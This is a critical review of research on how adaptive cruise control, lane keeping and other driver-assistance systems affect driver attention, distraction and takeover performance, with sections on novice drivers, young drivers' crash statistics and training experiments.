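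Of the 13 driver characteristics that remained in the analysis predicting takeover time, distance driven in the past year was the most influential. It received 11 points out of 100, compared with 1.5 for age and 0.8 for how often people used driver assistance. However, all 13 characteristics together explained only about 1% of the variation in takeover time, so even distance driven is a very weak predictor.

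For people who have driven for several years, recent distance is probably the better of the two measures, because it reflects how much they drive now and does not automatically increase with age. It can be misleading for new drivers. Someone who passed the test six months ago and drives at a rate of 20,000 km a year has covered 10,000 km in all, while someone who has driven 3,000 km a year for twenty years has covered 60,000 km. Annual distance would make the new driver appear far more experienced, even though the other has driven six times as far in total.

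Studies that compare novice and experienced drivers should therefore record how far each driver has driven, both in total and recently, and ideally on what kinds of road. A driver who has commuted ten thousand kilometres through a town may have learned little about using the mirror to judge how quickly a faster car is approaching on a motorway.

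## Driving skill, long use and loss of attention

Experienced drivers tend to control a car better after a takeover request, but the request has already alerted them. A Level 2 car may never issue one, so its driver has to stay attentive whenever the system is on. Driving experience could make this easier, because experienced drivers know what to look for, but experience with the system could make it harder, since someone who has seen ACC brake correctly many times has little reason to watch it the next time.

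Underload is psychologists' term for a level of mental demand so low that attention and performance suffer. People can therefore do worse at a task when it becomes easier. Automation helps those who have too much to do, but Young and Stanton point out in *Attention and automation*, a review of earlier research, that it often relieves people of demands they could already cope with.

### A theory of shrinking attention

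According to many theories, attention has a fixed upper limit, and people perform badly only when their tasks demand more than that limit. If so, automation should make drivers safer, because a driver who no longer has to control speed has more attention left for unexpected events.

In their malleable attentional resources theory, Young and Stanton propose instead that a driver's attentional capacity shrinks when demand falls. In an invented example, driving by hand takes 70 units of attention out of a capacity of 100, and an emergency takes 80, so the driver can cope. With automation on, driving takes only 20 units and capacity shrinks to 50, which is too little for the same emergency. Capacity would grow again with demand, but perhaps not in the second or two available for braking.

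Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, tested the idea in a driving simulator with four levels of automation. Participants also worked on a secondary task. The more answers they got right, the less attention driving must have required. To estimate capacity itself, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and calculated an attention ratio:

attention ratio = correct answers / total time spent looking at the secondary task

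For example, a driver steering by hand might give 30 correct answers while looking at the task for 60 seconds, a ratio of 0.5 answers per second. With automation, the same driver might give 60 correct answers in 150 seconds of looking, a ratio of 0.4. The larger number of answers means that driving has become easier, but the driver gives fewer correct answers per second of looking, which Young and Stanton interpret as a smaller capacity. In their experiment, this measure of capacity fell along with workload.

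### Four levels of driving skill

Skilled drivers might escape this effect, because they steer and brake with little conscious effort and automation relieves them of less. Or they might suffer more from it, because driving already demanded little of them.

*What's skill got to do with it?*, a chapter in a later book on driving automation, describes how Young and Stanton extended their experiment in work they published in 2007. They compared four levels of driving skill at each of four levels of automation. Automation reduced workload at every level of skill. With few exceptions, the attention ratio fell along with workload, whether or not the drivers were skilled.

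Skill made little difference to how demanding drivers said the task was. Results on the secondary task, however, depended on the combination of skill and automation, and the pattern was most distinctive at the extremes of both. So skilled and unskilled drivers don't respond to automation in the same way, but the experiment provides no evidence that skill prevents underload.

Research on anticipation has produced similar results. In a follow-up to He and Donmez's group's simulator experiment, with ACC and LKA both on, experienced drivers no longer looked more than novices at cues to upcoming traffic events. A secondary task did make drivers look at these cues less. A null result from one simulator study is not conclusive, but it raises the possibility that automation removes one of the main advantages of experience.

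### Braking when the automation fails

The theory's predictions about emergencies matter most for safety. In *Back to the future*, Young and Stanton (2007) measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked in a simulator under two levels of automation. Compared with earlier data from manual driving, they found what they call a striking increase in reaction times. They describe the increase as a feature of automated driving rather than of one group of drivers.

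In related experiments by the same two researchers, drivers responded to an unexpected failure 1 to 1.5 seconds later with automation than without (summarised in Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, 2019). At 110 km/h, a car travels 31 to 46 metres in that time.

The 2007 study's comparison is weakened by the lack of manual driving in the same experiment, since the earlier participants may have differed or faced a slightly different event. But other experiments have produced similar results. *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, a journal editorial, lists six later studies that replicated a 1997 finding that automation greatly reduces both workload and readiness to intervene. Stanton is an author of at least four of the six, so the list is less independent than it looks. Larsson and colleagues, whose study is not on the list, also found late responses with ACC.

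### Other explanations for late braking

Drivers using automation may well brake late even if their capacity has not changed. They may have moved a foot away from the pedal, or they may be waiting for the car to brake, as Larsson's first-time ACC users probably were. Young and Stanton's theory would explain the delay, but so would either of these simpler explanations.

The attention ratio may also overstate how much capacity shrinks with automation. A driver who is steering by hand has to glance at the secondary task and work out the answer with eyes back on the road, while a driver using automation can keep looking at the task while thinking. Drivers using automation therefore spend longer looking at the task for each answer, which lowers the ratio even if their capacity is the same.

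The theory also makes secondary-task scores harder to interpret. Researchers usually assume that the attention a driver uses for driving and the attention left over add up to a constant, but the total varies if capacity changes. Young and Stanton accept this and conclude that a better score on the secondary task still shows that driving has become easier, but not by how much.

Researchers could test the theory against its rivals by giving underloaded drivers a little more to do, which should improve their performance if low demand shrinks capacity. For example, drivers using ACC who have to keep up a simple conversation should brake sooner in an emergency than drivers who sit in silence. If drivers brake late because they are waiting for the car, the conversation should not help. Until researchers find such a benefit, it is safer to conclude only that automation lowers workload and delays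 braking, not that the lower workload causes the delay.

### Owners and borrowers on American roads

Drivers on the road choose whether to pick up a phone, whereas simulator participants do the secondary task they are given. Dunn and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute studied these choices for the AAA Foundation, using in-car video of two groups of drivers from the Washington, D.C., area.

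The researchers recorded the 30 owners in their own cars for about a year. These owners were familiar with their systems and said they trusted them. The 120 borrowers, most of whom had little or no experience of driver assistance, each drove one of ten study cars for four weeks after about an hour and a half of instruction.

The researchers analysed short clips of ordinary driving. They matched each ten-second clip of an owner using the systems with a clip of the same driver with them off, at a similar speed and time of day. The borrowers' clips lasted 15 seconds and were unmatched. Analysts recorded any secondary task, from handling a phone to talking to a passenger. The table compares driving with both ACC and lane keeping on to driving with neither.

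| Measure | Owners, systems on | Owners, systems off | Borrowers, systems on | Borrowers, systems off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a secondary task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Average time looking away from the road ahead | 2.02 s of 10 | 1.29 s of 10 | 2.51 s of 15 | 2.70 s of 15 |
| Clips with speeding (10 mph or more over the limit) | 11% | 17.5% | 19% | 16% |

Owners did other tasks while driving more often with the systems on than off, while borrowers did them less often. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news report on the study, describes experienced users as "nearly twice as likely" to drive distracted when using the systems. This overstates the result, because it is based on an odds ratio of 1.8 for tasks that occupy the eyes or hands.

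Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For secondary tasks of all kinds, the owners' odds were 0.58/0.42 = 1.38 with the systems on and 0.47/0.53 = 0.89 with them off, a ratio of about 1.5, but 58% is only 1.23 times 47%. If owners had used their eyes or hands for something else in 30% of clips with the systems off, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean about 44% with them on, which would still be a worrying increase but much less than double.

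The increase may also have a cause other than the automation. Dunn and colleagues point out that some drivers may switch the systems on because they already intend to do something else. A driver who turns on ACC and lane keeping to answer a message might have answered it anyway. In that case the systems may make answering it less dangerous, provided they can handle whatever happens next.

### From novelty to over-reliance

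Dunn and colleagues propose that the two groups differed because drivers pass through three phases. In the novelty phase, which the researchers think lasts at least several weeks, drivers test the systems and do not yet trust them much. In the second phase, regular operation, drivers have a working mental model of the systems and may begin to rely on them too heavily. In the third phase, experienced users know the systems well, use them often, and are at risk of underload and inattention.

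This is a reasonable account of how complacency might develop, but the study did not follow anyone through the phases. It compared people who had bought cars with these systems to people who had borrowed such cars. Owners had chosen the technology. Borrowers had to drive at least 60 miles every weekday and own a smartphone that could connect to the car. They also received detailed training, which owners may not have had. Any of these differences could affect how often people do other things at the wheel.

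The table also gives reason to doubt that trust made owners careless. If it had, one would expect owners to be much more distracted than borrowers while using the systems, but the two groups were about equally likely to be doing something besides driving. Owners did look away from the road for slightly more of the time, about 20% against 17%. The groups differed far more with the systems off, when borrowers were doing something else in 69% of clips and owners in 47%. Borrowers' longer clips gave a task more time to appear, which accounts for some of this gap, but their clips were just as long with the systems on.

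Five of the owners had bought their cars less than three months before joining the study. Excluding them raised the odds ratio for tasks involving the eyes or hands from 1.8 to about 2. This is better evidence for the phases, because everyone in the comparison was an owner, but the change is small and depends on five people.

The evidence on drowsiness does not fit the model well. If underload comes with long use, owners should have been drowsier than borrowers. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), reports signs of drowsiness in only 0.6% of the owners' trips. The borrowers were drowsy in 5.4% of clips with both systems on and 3.4% with neither on. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the owners may have made shorter trips or driven more by day.

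The study also leaves open whether distraction made drivers less safe. Secondary tasks did not significantly affect the rate of crashes and near-crashes per minute of driving in either group. Borrowers had a significantly higher rate when the systems were on, while the owners' rate did not differ significantly. However, NHTSA's *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions*, an earlier analysis of the borrowers' drives, found no relationship between the rate and which systems were on. The borrowers had only 71 such events, five of them minor crashes, so a different method of counting could easily change the result.

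### Four weeks with the same drivers

Researchers can avoid comparing owners with borrowers by following the same people over time. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, did this in the four-week trial in which distraction increased in two of three groups. They work at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. They lent two Volvo saloons to 29 Boston-area drivers, 22 of whom had never driven a car with ACC.

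The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that combines ACC with continuous steering. Volvo dealers updated its software twice during the trial, so the researchers analysed three groups separately: A before the updates, B between them and C after both. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time that drivers spent doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen or eating.

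| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were less careful. This change occurred within individual groups, as the idea of a novelty phase predicts. With Pilot Assist, Group A also had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time in the second fortnight, up from 0.5% in the first. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. With ACC alone, no group showed a significant overall increase.

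The percentages for groups A and B are less reliable than they look, because these drivers hardly used the system. In the second fortnight, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total. They were distracted for 24.7% of that time, or roughly nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. Their use of phones and screens fell. One driver eating a long meal could have produced much of the increase in distraction. The estimate of how much group B's odds of distraction rose is therefore very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.8 times. For group A the interval runs from 0.96 to 11.2, so that group's overall increase is not statistically significant.

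Group C provides far more data, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist use over the four weeks. Its drivers may have passed through a careful phase too quickly for the researchers to see it. By the end of the first two weeks, each had used the system for an average of two hours on the roads analysed, while drivers in the other groups had used it for about 12 minutes. If caution wears off after minutes of use rather than weeks of ownership, all three groups could have followed the same course. The novelty phase would then be much shorter than Dunn and colleagues suppose.

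Other factors could also explain group C's behaviour. Its instructor had emphasised the benefits of the systems, whereas the instruction for the earlier groups had emphasised their limits. One software update had also made the automatic steering disengage less often. The other had made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent, but they evidently did not keep the drivers' attention on the road.

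Distraction also rose significantly during manual driving in groups A and C. Some of the change may therefore come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras, or from a habit they carry over from the automation. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite an experiment by Miller and Boyle in which people who had driven with LKA kept taking long looks away from the road after returning to manual control. If such habits carry over, comparing a driver's behaviour with the system on and off will underestimate the system's effect.

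None of this evidence is about new drivers. The owners in Dunn's study had at least two years of driving experience, no participant in either of that study's groups was under 25, and the Boston drivers were mostly middle-aged. Experienced drivers became distracted in these studies, so years of practice do not prevent it, but the studies cannot show whether novices would be distracted sooner or more often.

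### How drivers describe the change

Video can show a driver reaching for a phone, but not why the driver thought it was safe. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australians, who had been driving their current cars for 2.3 years on average. Many described gradually becoming less involved in driving, and one said of ACC, "It's easy to become quite lazy".

The same driver described arriving at traffic lights with no memory of having stopped. The car had stopped itself behind another vehicle. On another occasion, the driver approached a red light, wondered why the car was not slowing down, and had to brake quickly. ACC had not slowed the car because there was no vehicle ahead to follow. The driver knew about this limit and could explain it in the interview, but did not remember it in time. A test of the driver's mental model would not have revealed this lapse.

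Several participants used ACC when they were tired, reasoning that it would react faster than they could. This complicates the evidence on underload, since tired drivers who switch ACC on will make it look as though ACC causes drowsiness. ACC may also cause drowsiness, as some participants reported "zoning out" or even falling asleep on long journeys with ACC or ordinary cruise control on.

Other drivers, who trusted BSD, admitted that they no longer looked over their shoulder. One habitually took the absence of a signal as proof that the lane was clear, even in cars without BSD. Over-reliance on BSD can therefore be most dangerous after the driver switches to a car without it. This evidence suggests that the habit of checking mirrors, which may have made the Polish drivers slow to trust BSD, is worth keeping.

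Participants also took risks that they would not have taken when driving manually. In a mild case, one who normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit set ACC to the limit. Others followed the car ahead more closely or took their hands off the wheel. A few described changes for the better. One driver kept further back from other cars to avoid setting off the collision warning.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe these changes as a loop. Drivers trust a system more as they use it, and once their trust exceeds their understanding of it, they pay less attention, accept more risk and let some skills decline. Their response to warnings then affects how much they trust the system later. The interviews include examples of each step but do not show how common the steps are or whether they happen in this order. The researchers do not report how many of the 60 interviewees described each change,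 or compare recent buyers with long-standing owners. They also acknowledge that people may describe their driving too favourably, and that one researcher did most of the coding.

### Where the freed attention goes

A driver who no longer has to adjust the speed or hold the lane could watch other road users more closely. Cooperative ACC users in the Federal Highway Administration's simulator paid increasing attention to the road, which fits this view, and Lee and colleagues' drivers at least looked at hazards no later with Level 2 on.

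Some evidence from real roads also supports this. Dunn and colleagues describe early results from an MIT study by Fridman and others, in which Tesla drivers using Autopilot remained alert enough to deal with difficult situations, either acting in advance or responding immediately. But the study examined situations in which the driver's response had switched Autopilot off, so it could easily miss drivers who should have responded and did not. Tesla drivers interviewed by Lin and others said they kept a margin of safety and had learned when they could safely do other things, which is a kind of skill if they judge those situations correctly.

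Stanton, Young and Walker, in *The psychology of driving automation*, reject the premise of this view. They argue that drivers are unlikely to have spare attention to redirect, because a driver's capacity depends on the demands of the task. This follows if their theory is right, but in their own experiments, drivers got more of a secondary task done with automation on, so they had at least some attention available for something other than driving.

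It seems more likely that drivers can watch their surroundings better with automation but often choose not to. Participants in a short simulator session have little to look at except the road, while an owner driving to work has a phone and may have seen the car handle the same motorway every day for a year. Even drivers who keep looking may fail to act, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments showed.

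A fair test of the hopeful view would therefore have to measure more than where drivers look. It could study people in their own cars after months of ordinary driving, and check whether they notice a cyclist at the edge of the road sooner with the systems on than with them off, and slow down in time. For now, drivers who have grown comfortable with a Level 2 system would do well to take that as a reason to look up more often.

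## What assistance does for novice drivers

Researchers have recorded drivers becoming distracted while using Level 2 systems, and nearly all of those drivers had years of experience. Novices have more to gain from assistance because they crash far more often than experienced drivers.

In Great Britain, drivers aged 17 to 24 held 6.3% of full licences in 2025 but made up 19% of the car drivers who died, according to Department for Transport figures cited in Get Driving Test Ready's guide for learners, *Why Young Drivers Crash More, and the Habits That Cut the Risk* (2026). Per licence, they were about 3.5 times as likely to die as older drivers. In Northern Ireland, drivers aged 17 to 23 held 8% of licences in 2024 but accounted for 24% of fatal or serious collisions.

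Young drivers' crashes also endanger other people. According to the *Young Driver Safety Report 2026* (2026) from Brake, a British road safety charity, 29% of the victims of these crashes are the young drivers, 21% are their passengers and 50% are other road users.

These figures cover young drivers rather than novices. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) defines a younger driver by age alone, so the figures include a 24-year-old with seven years of practice but exclude a 40-year-old who passed the test last month. The number of licence holders is also a crude measure of exposure. If young people drive less than others, their risk per kilometre is even higher than these figures suggest.

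### Which mistakes a system could catch

British police officers can record what they think contributed to a fatal or serious collision. The table gives the share of collisions in which they recorded each factor in 2024 and 2025, according to Get Driving Test Ready. The last column adds systems that could plausibly help.

| Factor | Drivers aged 17–24 | Drivers aged 25–69 | Systems that could help |
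|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective observation | 31% | 30% | BSD, collision warning, emergency braking |
| Exceeding the speed limit | 21% | 8% | Speed limit warning or limiter |
| Too fast for conditions | 19% | 8% | Curve speed warning, in some cases |
| Aggressive or reckless driving | 17% | 8% | Few, if the driver ignores warnings |
| Inexperience | 16% | 2% | Depends on the mistake |
| Distraction | 9% | 8% | Lane departure and collision warnings, emergency braking |

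Young drivers stand out most for inexperience and speed. ACC does little about speeding, because it will hold a speed above the limit. Observation failures are recorded in a similar share of young and older drivers' serious collisions, but young drivers have more of these collisions per licence and so more observation failures per driver. The department warns that these figures are based on officers' opinions, and an officer can hardly tell whether a driver failed to look or failed to anticipate what was coming.

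Some of the extra risk has little to do with the mistakes that ADAS can correct. Young drivers made up 38% of the car drivers killed or seriously injured at 2 am between 2021 and 2025, and 29% of those who died were not wearing a seat belt, counting only cases where the police knew whether one was worn.

*Novice and Young Drivers and Advanced Driver Assistant Systems*, a research review (Mansourifar, Nadimi and Golbabaei, 2025), cites a much more optimistic American estimate of the possible benefit. Using crash data from 2016 to 2019, Mueller and Cicchino calculated that frontal crash prevention, blind spot monitoring and lane departure prevention, combined with features designed for teenagers, could prevent up to 41% of teenage drivers' crashes and 78% of the deaths. These figures are estimates of potential benefit, not measured reductions. Teenagers who ignore warnings or switch them off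 get less protection than the calculation assumes.

### What the 2025 review found

Mansourifar and colleagues searched three databases for research published between 1995 and March 2024 and found 450 records. They removed 22 duplicates, rejected 344 records after reading the titles and abstracts, and excluded another 56 after reading the full papers. That left 28, and they added four more from the papers' references.

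According to the review, most of the 32 studies found that assistance benefited young and novice drivers, while some found little or no effect. The benefit depended on the system and on what the researchers measured.

| System | Drivers studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | US drivers aged 15–25, from crash records | 46% fewer front-to-rear collisions |
| Collision warning at intersections | 30 men aged 20–25 | Earlier reactions, lower speeds, fewer crashes |
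| Head-up display warning of hidden hazards | 48 drivers aged 18–25 | More likely to notice hidden pedestrians and vehicles |
| Lane departure warning | 40 younger and 38 older drivers | Returned to the lane 1.34 seconds sooner, but drifted as often |
| Forward collision warning | 40 people aged 22–45, the novices without a licence | Small benefit for novices |
| Speed limit warning | 15 inexperienced and 15 experienced drivers | Little effect, and young drivers who tended to speed responded less |

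Drivers drifted out of their lane just as often with the lane departure warning, so it did not help them avoid the mistake, but it did help them correct it. They returned to the lane 1.34 seconds sooner. A car at 110 km/h covers 41 metres in that time, so the earlier return could easily prevent a collision.

The evidence on emergency braking is the most direct because the researchers counted real crashes. However, Mansourifar and colleagues note that drivers with and without the system may have differed in how much and how riskily they drove, which may have influenced the result. A teenager driving a parent's new car may well also drive under stricter rules than one who has bought an old car.

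Warnings seem to help least with deliberate risk-taking. They help a driver who has not noticed a car at a junction, but someone speeding on purpose already knows they are going too fast.

The review's overall conclusion deserves less weight than its individual results. Its stated criteria allow only original research from peer-reviewed journals, but one of the 32 studies is a master's thesis and another is an insurance institute's bulletin. Many of the studies are not really about novices. The "younger" drivers in the lane departure experiment averaged 35, and several studies asked people only whether they liked the technology. The number of such studies with favourable results is weak evidence about whether ADAS makes new drivers safer.

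### A trial with forty teenagers

The most useful trial in the review tested novice drivers on real roads. Buonarosa and others randomly assigned forty American teenagers, all over 16, to two groups of twenty. One group had a system that warned of forward collisions, lane departures, dangerous lane changes or merges, and excessive speed on bends. The other group received no warnings.

Teenagers who received the warnings left their lane 24% less often than those who did not. Because drivers were randomly assigned to the groups, the system probably caused the difference, but twenty drivers per group are too few to measure its size precisely. The teenagers with the warnings would not necessarily have had 24% fewer crashes, since most lane departures end harmlessly.

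The results for following other cars were less encouraging. Jermakian and others analyzed forty drivers aged 16 and 17 and found better lane keeping and more use of turn signals with the same four warnings, but their results suggested that the system may encourage drivers to follow more closely. Bao and others found that teenagers braked harder than adults, and that the difference grew when the warnings were on. Mansourifar and colleagues interpret this as a possible harm, which it could be if the teenagers were leaving shorter gaps because they expected an alarm. But braking hard may also be the right response to a collision warning.

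Kidd and Buonarosa found no significant difference between teenagers with and without warnings in how likely they were to be distracted by another activity while driving. This is mildly reassuring, because the warnings apparently did not lead them to look away.

Up to five of the 32 papers may draw on this one trial, because they describe teenagers with the same kind of warning system and share several researchers. If so, there are fewer separate studies of novices than papers about them.

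### Steering and speed control are different

Almost all this evidence concerns systems that leave ordinary driving to the driver. A lane departure warning activates only when the car starts to drift out of its lane, and emergency braking may not activate for months. The novice still chooses the speed, holds the lane and checks the mirrors on every trip.

ACC and continuous lane centering take over some of that work the whole time they are on. The review contains very little about how they affect novices' driving. One field test included ACC, but the review reports only the system sensitivity that drivers of different ages wanted. An Austrian study of 100 drivers compared trust in and acceptance of a semi-automated system by age. So the review's favourable conclusion may not apply to new drivers who use Level 2 on the motorway.

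In *Introducing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) into drivers' training and testing*, the master's thesis in the review, Tsapi (2015) asked 40 Dutch learners about adaptive cruise control (ACC). More than half confused it with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed without regard to the car in front. The reverse mistake would be worse, because a driver who takes ordinary cruise control for ACC will wait for the car to brake when it won't.

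The learners saw adaptive cruise control (ACC) mainly as a comfort feature and thought blind spot detection (BSD) was more useful for safety. Learners who were more confident in their driving saw less need for ACC (correlation −0.318). The answers of 48 experienced drivers did not differ significantly from the learners'. These are opinions about systems that people had mostly seen in a short video, so they are weak evidence of how drivers would use the systems on the road.

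### The worry about lost practice

A driver who learns with constant help gets less practice at whatever the system does. With adaptive cruise control on, a new driver does not have to continually choose a following distance or learn how early to ease off the accelerator when traffic slows. With lane centering, the driver makes fewer of the small steering corrections that become automatic with practice. Blind-spot detection does not control the car, but a driver who has always had the warning light may never form the habit of looking over the shoulder, which some experienced Australian drivers admitted to losing.

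The worry is more serious in the first months of solo driving, when practice sharply reduces crash risk, because hours with the car steering itself could replace some of that practice.

Many teenagers and parents share this concern. In an American survey of 1,000 teenagers and 1,003 parents described by Mansourifar and colleagues, 65% of the teenagers and 71% of the parents agreed that adolescents should learn to drive without ADAS. In another study, many parents of new drivers worried that ADAS might hinder the development of safe habits, though most of them also thought it had made their own teenager safer. Both beliefs can be true, because a system can prevent crashes now and still leave the driver less skilled later.

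Research on how people learn movements gives the worry some theoretical support. In many laboratory tasks, people who receive guidance on every attempt do better during practice than those who receive it only sometimes, but worse after the guidance stops. In 1984, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis, which holds that learners come to depend on the help and pay too little attention to the sights and sensations that would let them detect their own errors.

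Researchers measure learning in a later test without assistance. Suppose one learner practises with lane centering and strays an average of 10 cm from the middle of the lane, while another practises without it and strays 30 cm. When both then drive without assistance, the first strays 40 cm and the second 25 cm. An instructor who saw only the practice sessions would wrongly judge the first learner to be the better driver.

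The effect is less consistent in complicated tasks, where beginners may need frequent help to make any progress. Driving is complicated, and the harm should also depend on the kind of help. A warning that sounds only after an error still leaves the learner to steer, and may teach the learner what drifting feels like. A system that steers continuously removes most of the errors a driver could learn from.

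Stefan de Groot, Joost de Winter and others at Delft came close to a direct test in 2011, although their system only gave feedback and did not steer. They had people without a driving licence practise keeping to a lane in a simulator. For one group, the seat vibrated whenever the car was more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. These learners kept their lane better during practice than those who received no such feedback, but their advantage shrank once the researchers turned the vibration off. The vibration improved performance during practice more than it improved learning, which fits part of the guidance hypothesis, but it did not clearly leave people worse off.

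The argument that continuous assistance weakens a learner's driving is plausible, but it rests mostly on analogy. To settle the question, researchers would randomly assign new drivers to spend their first months with or without adaptive cruise control and lane centering, then have everyone drive without these systems. Mansourifar and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2024, describe no such trial and call for long-term comparisons of novices who use assistance with novices who don't.

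Until there is better evidence, a sensible compromise is to keep warnings and emergency braking on from the start, and ACC and lane centering off for much of the early driving. Corrective LKA can stay on too, since it acts only when the car drifts. The novice loses little protection this way, because the best evidence of benefit is for the systems that stay on. Some parents in the reviewed research similarly suggested that ADAS becomes a valuable tool after the initial learning period.

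### What young drivers say they do with the systems

Misuse is a more immediate problem than the gradual loss of practice, and a German survey commissioned by the insurer AXA in September 2026 suggests that it is common among young people. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Umfrage*, which carries a news agency report, 48% of respondents aged 18 to 24 said they had used assistance systems so that they could do other things at the wheel, such as looking at a phone or eating. Among young men the figure was 63%. If the survey included equal numbers of young men and women, the figure for young women was about 33%.

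Across all ages, 19% of men and 7% of women admitted to it, or about 13% overall if the sexes were equally represented. So the youngest drivers were more than three times as likely as the average respondent to admit it.

Interia Motoryzacja's *Systemy wsparcia kierowcy*, a Polish article on the same German survey, reports that 12% of people who drove at least five days a week admitted to misuse, and presents them as experienced drivers who use the systems more cautiously. But 12% is barely below the average of roughly 13%, and people who drive often have not necessarily been driving for long. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence that misuse varies with practice, though it does provide good evidence that it varies with age.

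The 48% figure also includes everyone who said they had ever done this, so someone who once ate a sandwich with ACC on counts the same as someone who texts on every trip. The news reports do not give the sample size, and a survey of the general population may include few young men. They also give no figure for how many young drivers use a phone when driving without assistance, which is needed to judge whether the systems are to blame. The insurer has a commercial interest in road safety and publicity, but that is no reason to think it invented the answers.

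If anything, people tend to under-report behaviour they know is dangerous. Self-reports also cover young drivers, whom the American video studies largely missed. The wording of the question links the distraction to the system, since these respondents said they looked away because they were counting on the car. A car that brakes or steers gives a driver much more reason to look away than a warning does, which may explain why warnings, by contrast, did not increase distraction in the teenage trial.

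Interia Motoryzacja reports that 37% of respondents in the same survey said a system had helped them out of a dangerous situation, while 22% said a system had put them in a danger that would not otherwise have arisen. These figures do not show that the systems do more good than harm, since the incidents may have differed greatly in severity. Drivers can also easily miss the harm, because someone who drifts while reading a message and feels the car steer back will probably remember that the system helped.

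## Training experiments with novice and experienced drivers

A young driver who texts while the car steers may not know what the system can miss, or may know and look away anyway. Explaining the system's limits could help in the first case but would do little in the second. Researchers have therefore tested training that targets what drivers know about a system, how responsible they feel for watching it, where they look, or how well they have practiced taking over. Several trials combine these aims, which makes it hard to tell which part of the training worked.

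### Explaining what a system cannot do

The cheapest training is a written description, which most drivers already have in the owner's manual. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether such information helps people decide when to take over. Their 28 participants sat in a simulator and watched videos of city streets as if a partially automated car were driving them through the city. Only one of the two groups had received information about the system's functions and limits. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they thought the car could no longer cope and they would have taken over on a real road.

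The researchers used the description of the system to decide beforehand which videos required a takeover. They included videos that did not require one because drivers can take over unnecessarily as well as fail to take over when they should. Someone who pressed the button in every video would catch every failure but get no use out of the system. Overall, the information did not appear to help participants decide correctly, and it did not change their mental models enough.

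With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It is also unclear how far the results apply to new drivers, because the participants may have been new only to automation. Boelhouwer, Van den Beukel and colleagues (2018) called them novice drivers in the title of the published data, but the paper's title mentions only drivers.

Training might work better if it described the systems better. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, compared the manuals of 12 carmakers and found that even the systems' names differ. One carmaker calls ACC "Dynamic Radar Cruise Control" and another calls it "Distronic Plus". The researchers built their own training around eight situations that the systems may not handle. For ACC these were a motorcycle ahead, a car cutting in, hard braking by the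 car in front, and a stationary vehicle. For LKA they were fog, a lane closed with cones, a sharp bend and faded lane markings.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used lane-keeping assist (LKA) or adaptive cruise control (ACC) to one of three kinds of training. Some read extracts from owners' manuals, some studied a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and some practised eight situations in a simulator. Those who studied the guide did best. They scored higher on a quiz than those who read the manuals, and on the road they switched on LKA 1.4 times as often and ACC 1.45 times as often.

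The researchers describe this as safer engagement, but people who switch a system on more often are not necessarily driving more safely. The quiz result is more useful because it suggests that drivers can learn more from a few clear pages on where a system fails than from a manual, and that a simulator is not always worth the expense.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Singer and others in which people became overconfident when training stressed what a system can do, even though the information was accurate.

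### Better knowledge, similar decisions

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments run for the AAA Foundation, with 60 people in each. Participants took a knowledge test before and after training. They then drove in a simulator with ACC, LKA and a Level 2 combination, and met situations where they needed to intervene.

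The first experiment varied the training content. All participants learned what each system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it is unreliable. One group learned only this, another also answered questions and got feedback, and a third also learned about the driver's responsibilities, such as avoiding distraction and not trusting the system to do things it cannot do.

The second experiment varied the training method. Half the participants learned from videos and half in a real car. In each group, some only watched a demonstration, while others took part, either by answering questions during the videos or by driving the car on a closed course with the systems on.

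Knowledge improved with every kind of training, and feedback produced the largest gains. People learned more in the car than from videos, but whether they drove or watched there made no difference to their knowledge. None of the methods significantly improved decisions about switching the systems off when they would not work reliably. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in some comparisons, but not consistently.

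The training methods that taught drivers the most did not clearly make them act better than the methods that taught them less. The experiments do not show whether training itself improves drivers' decisions, because every participant received training that covered the systems' limits, which left no untrained drivers for comparison.

### Why knowledge may not lead to action

Suppose a driver has learned that ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle, and there is a broken-down van ahead. The driver has to recognise that the van is the kind of obstacle the training was about, and then brake in time. The chance that the training pays off is therefore a product:

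P(brakes in time) = P(knows the limit) × P(recognises the situation, if they know) × P(brakes in time, if they recognise it)

In an invented example, training raises the share of drivers who know the limit from 60% to 90%. Half of those who know it recognise the situation, and 70% of those who recognise it brake in time. The share who brake because of what they know then rises from 21% to about 32%. An improvement of 30 percentage points on the test has become one of about ten points on the road, which an experiment with 15 or 20 drivers per group can easily miss. (The formula leaves out drivers who know nothing about ACC and brake anyway because there is a van in the way.)

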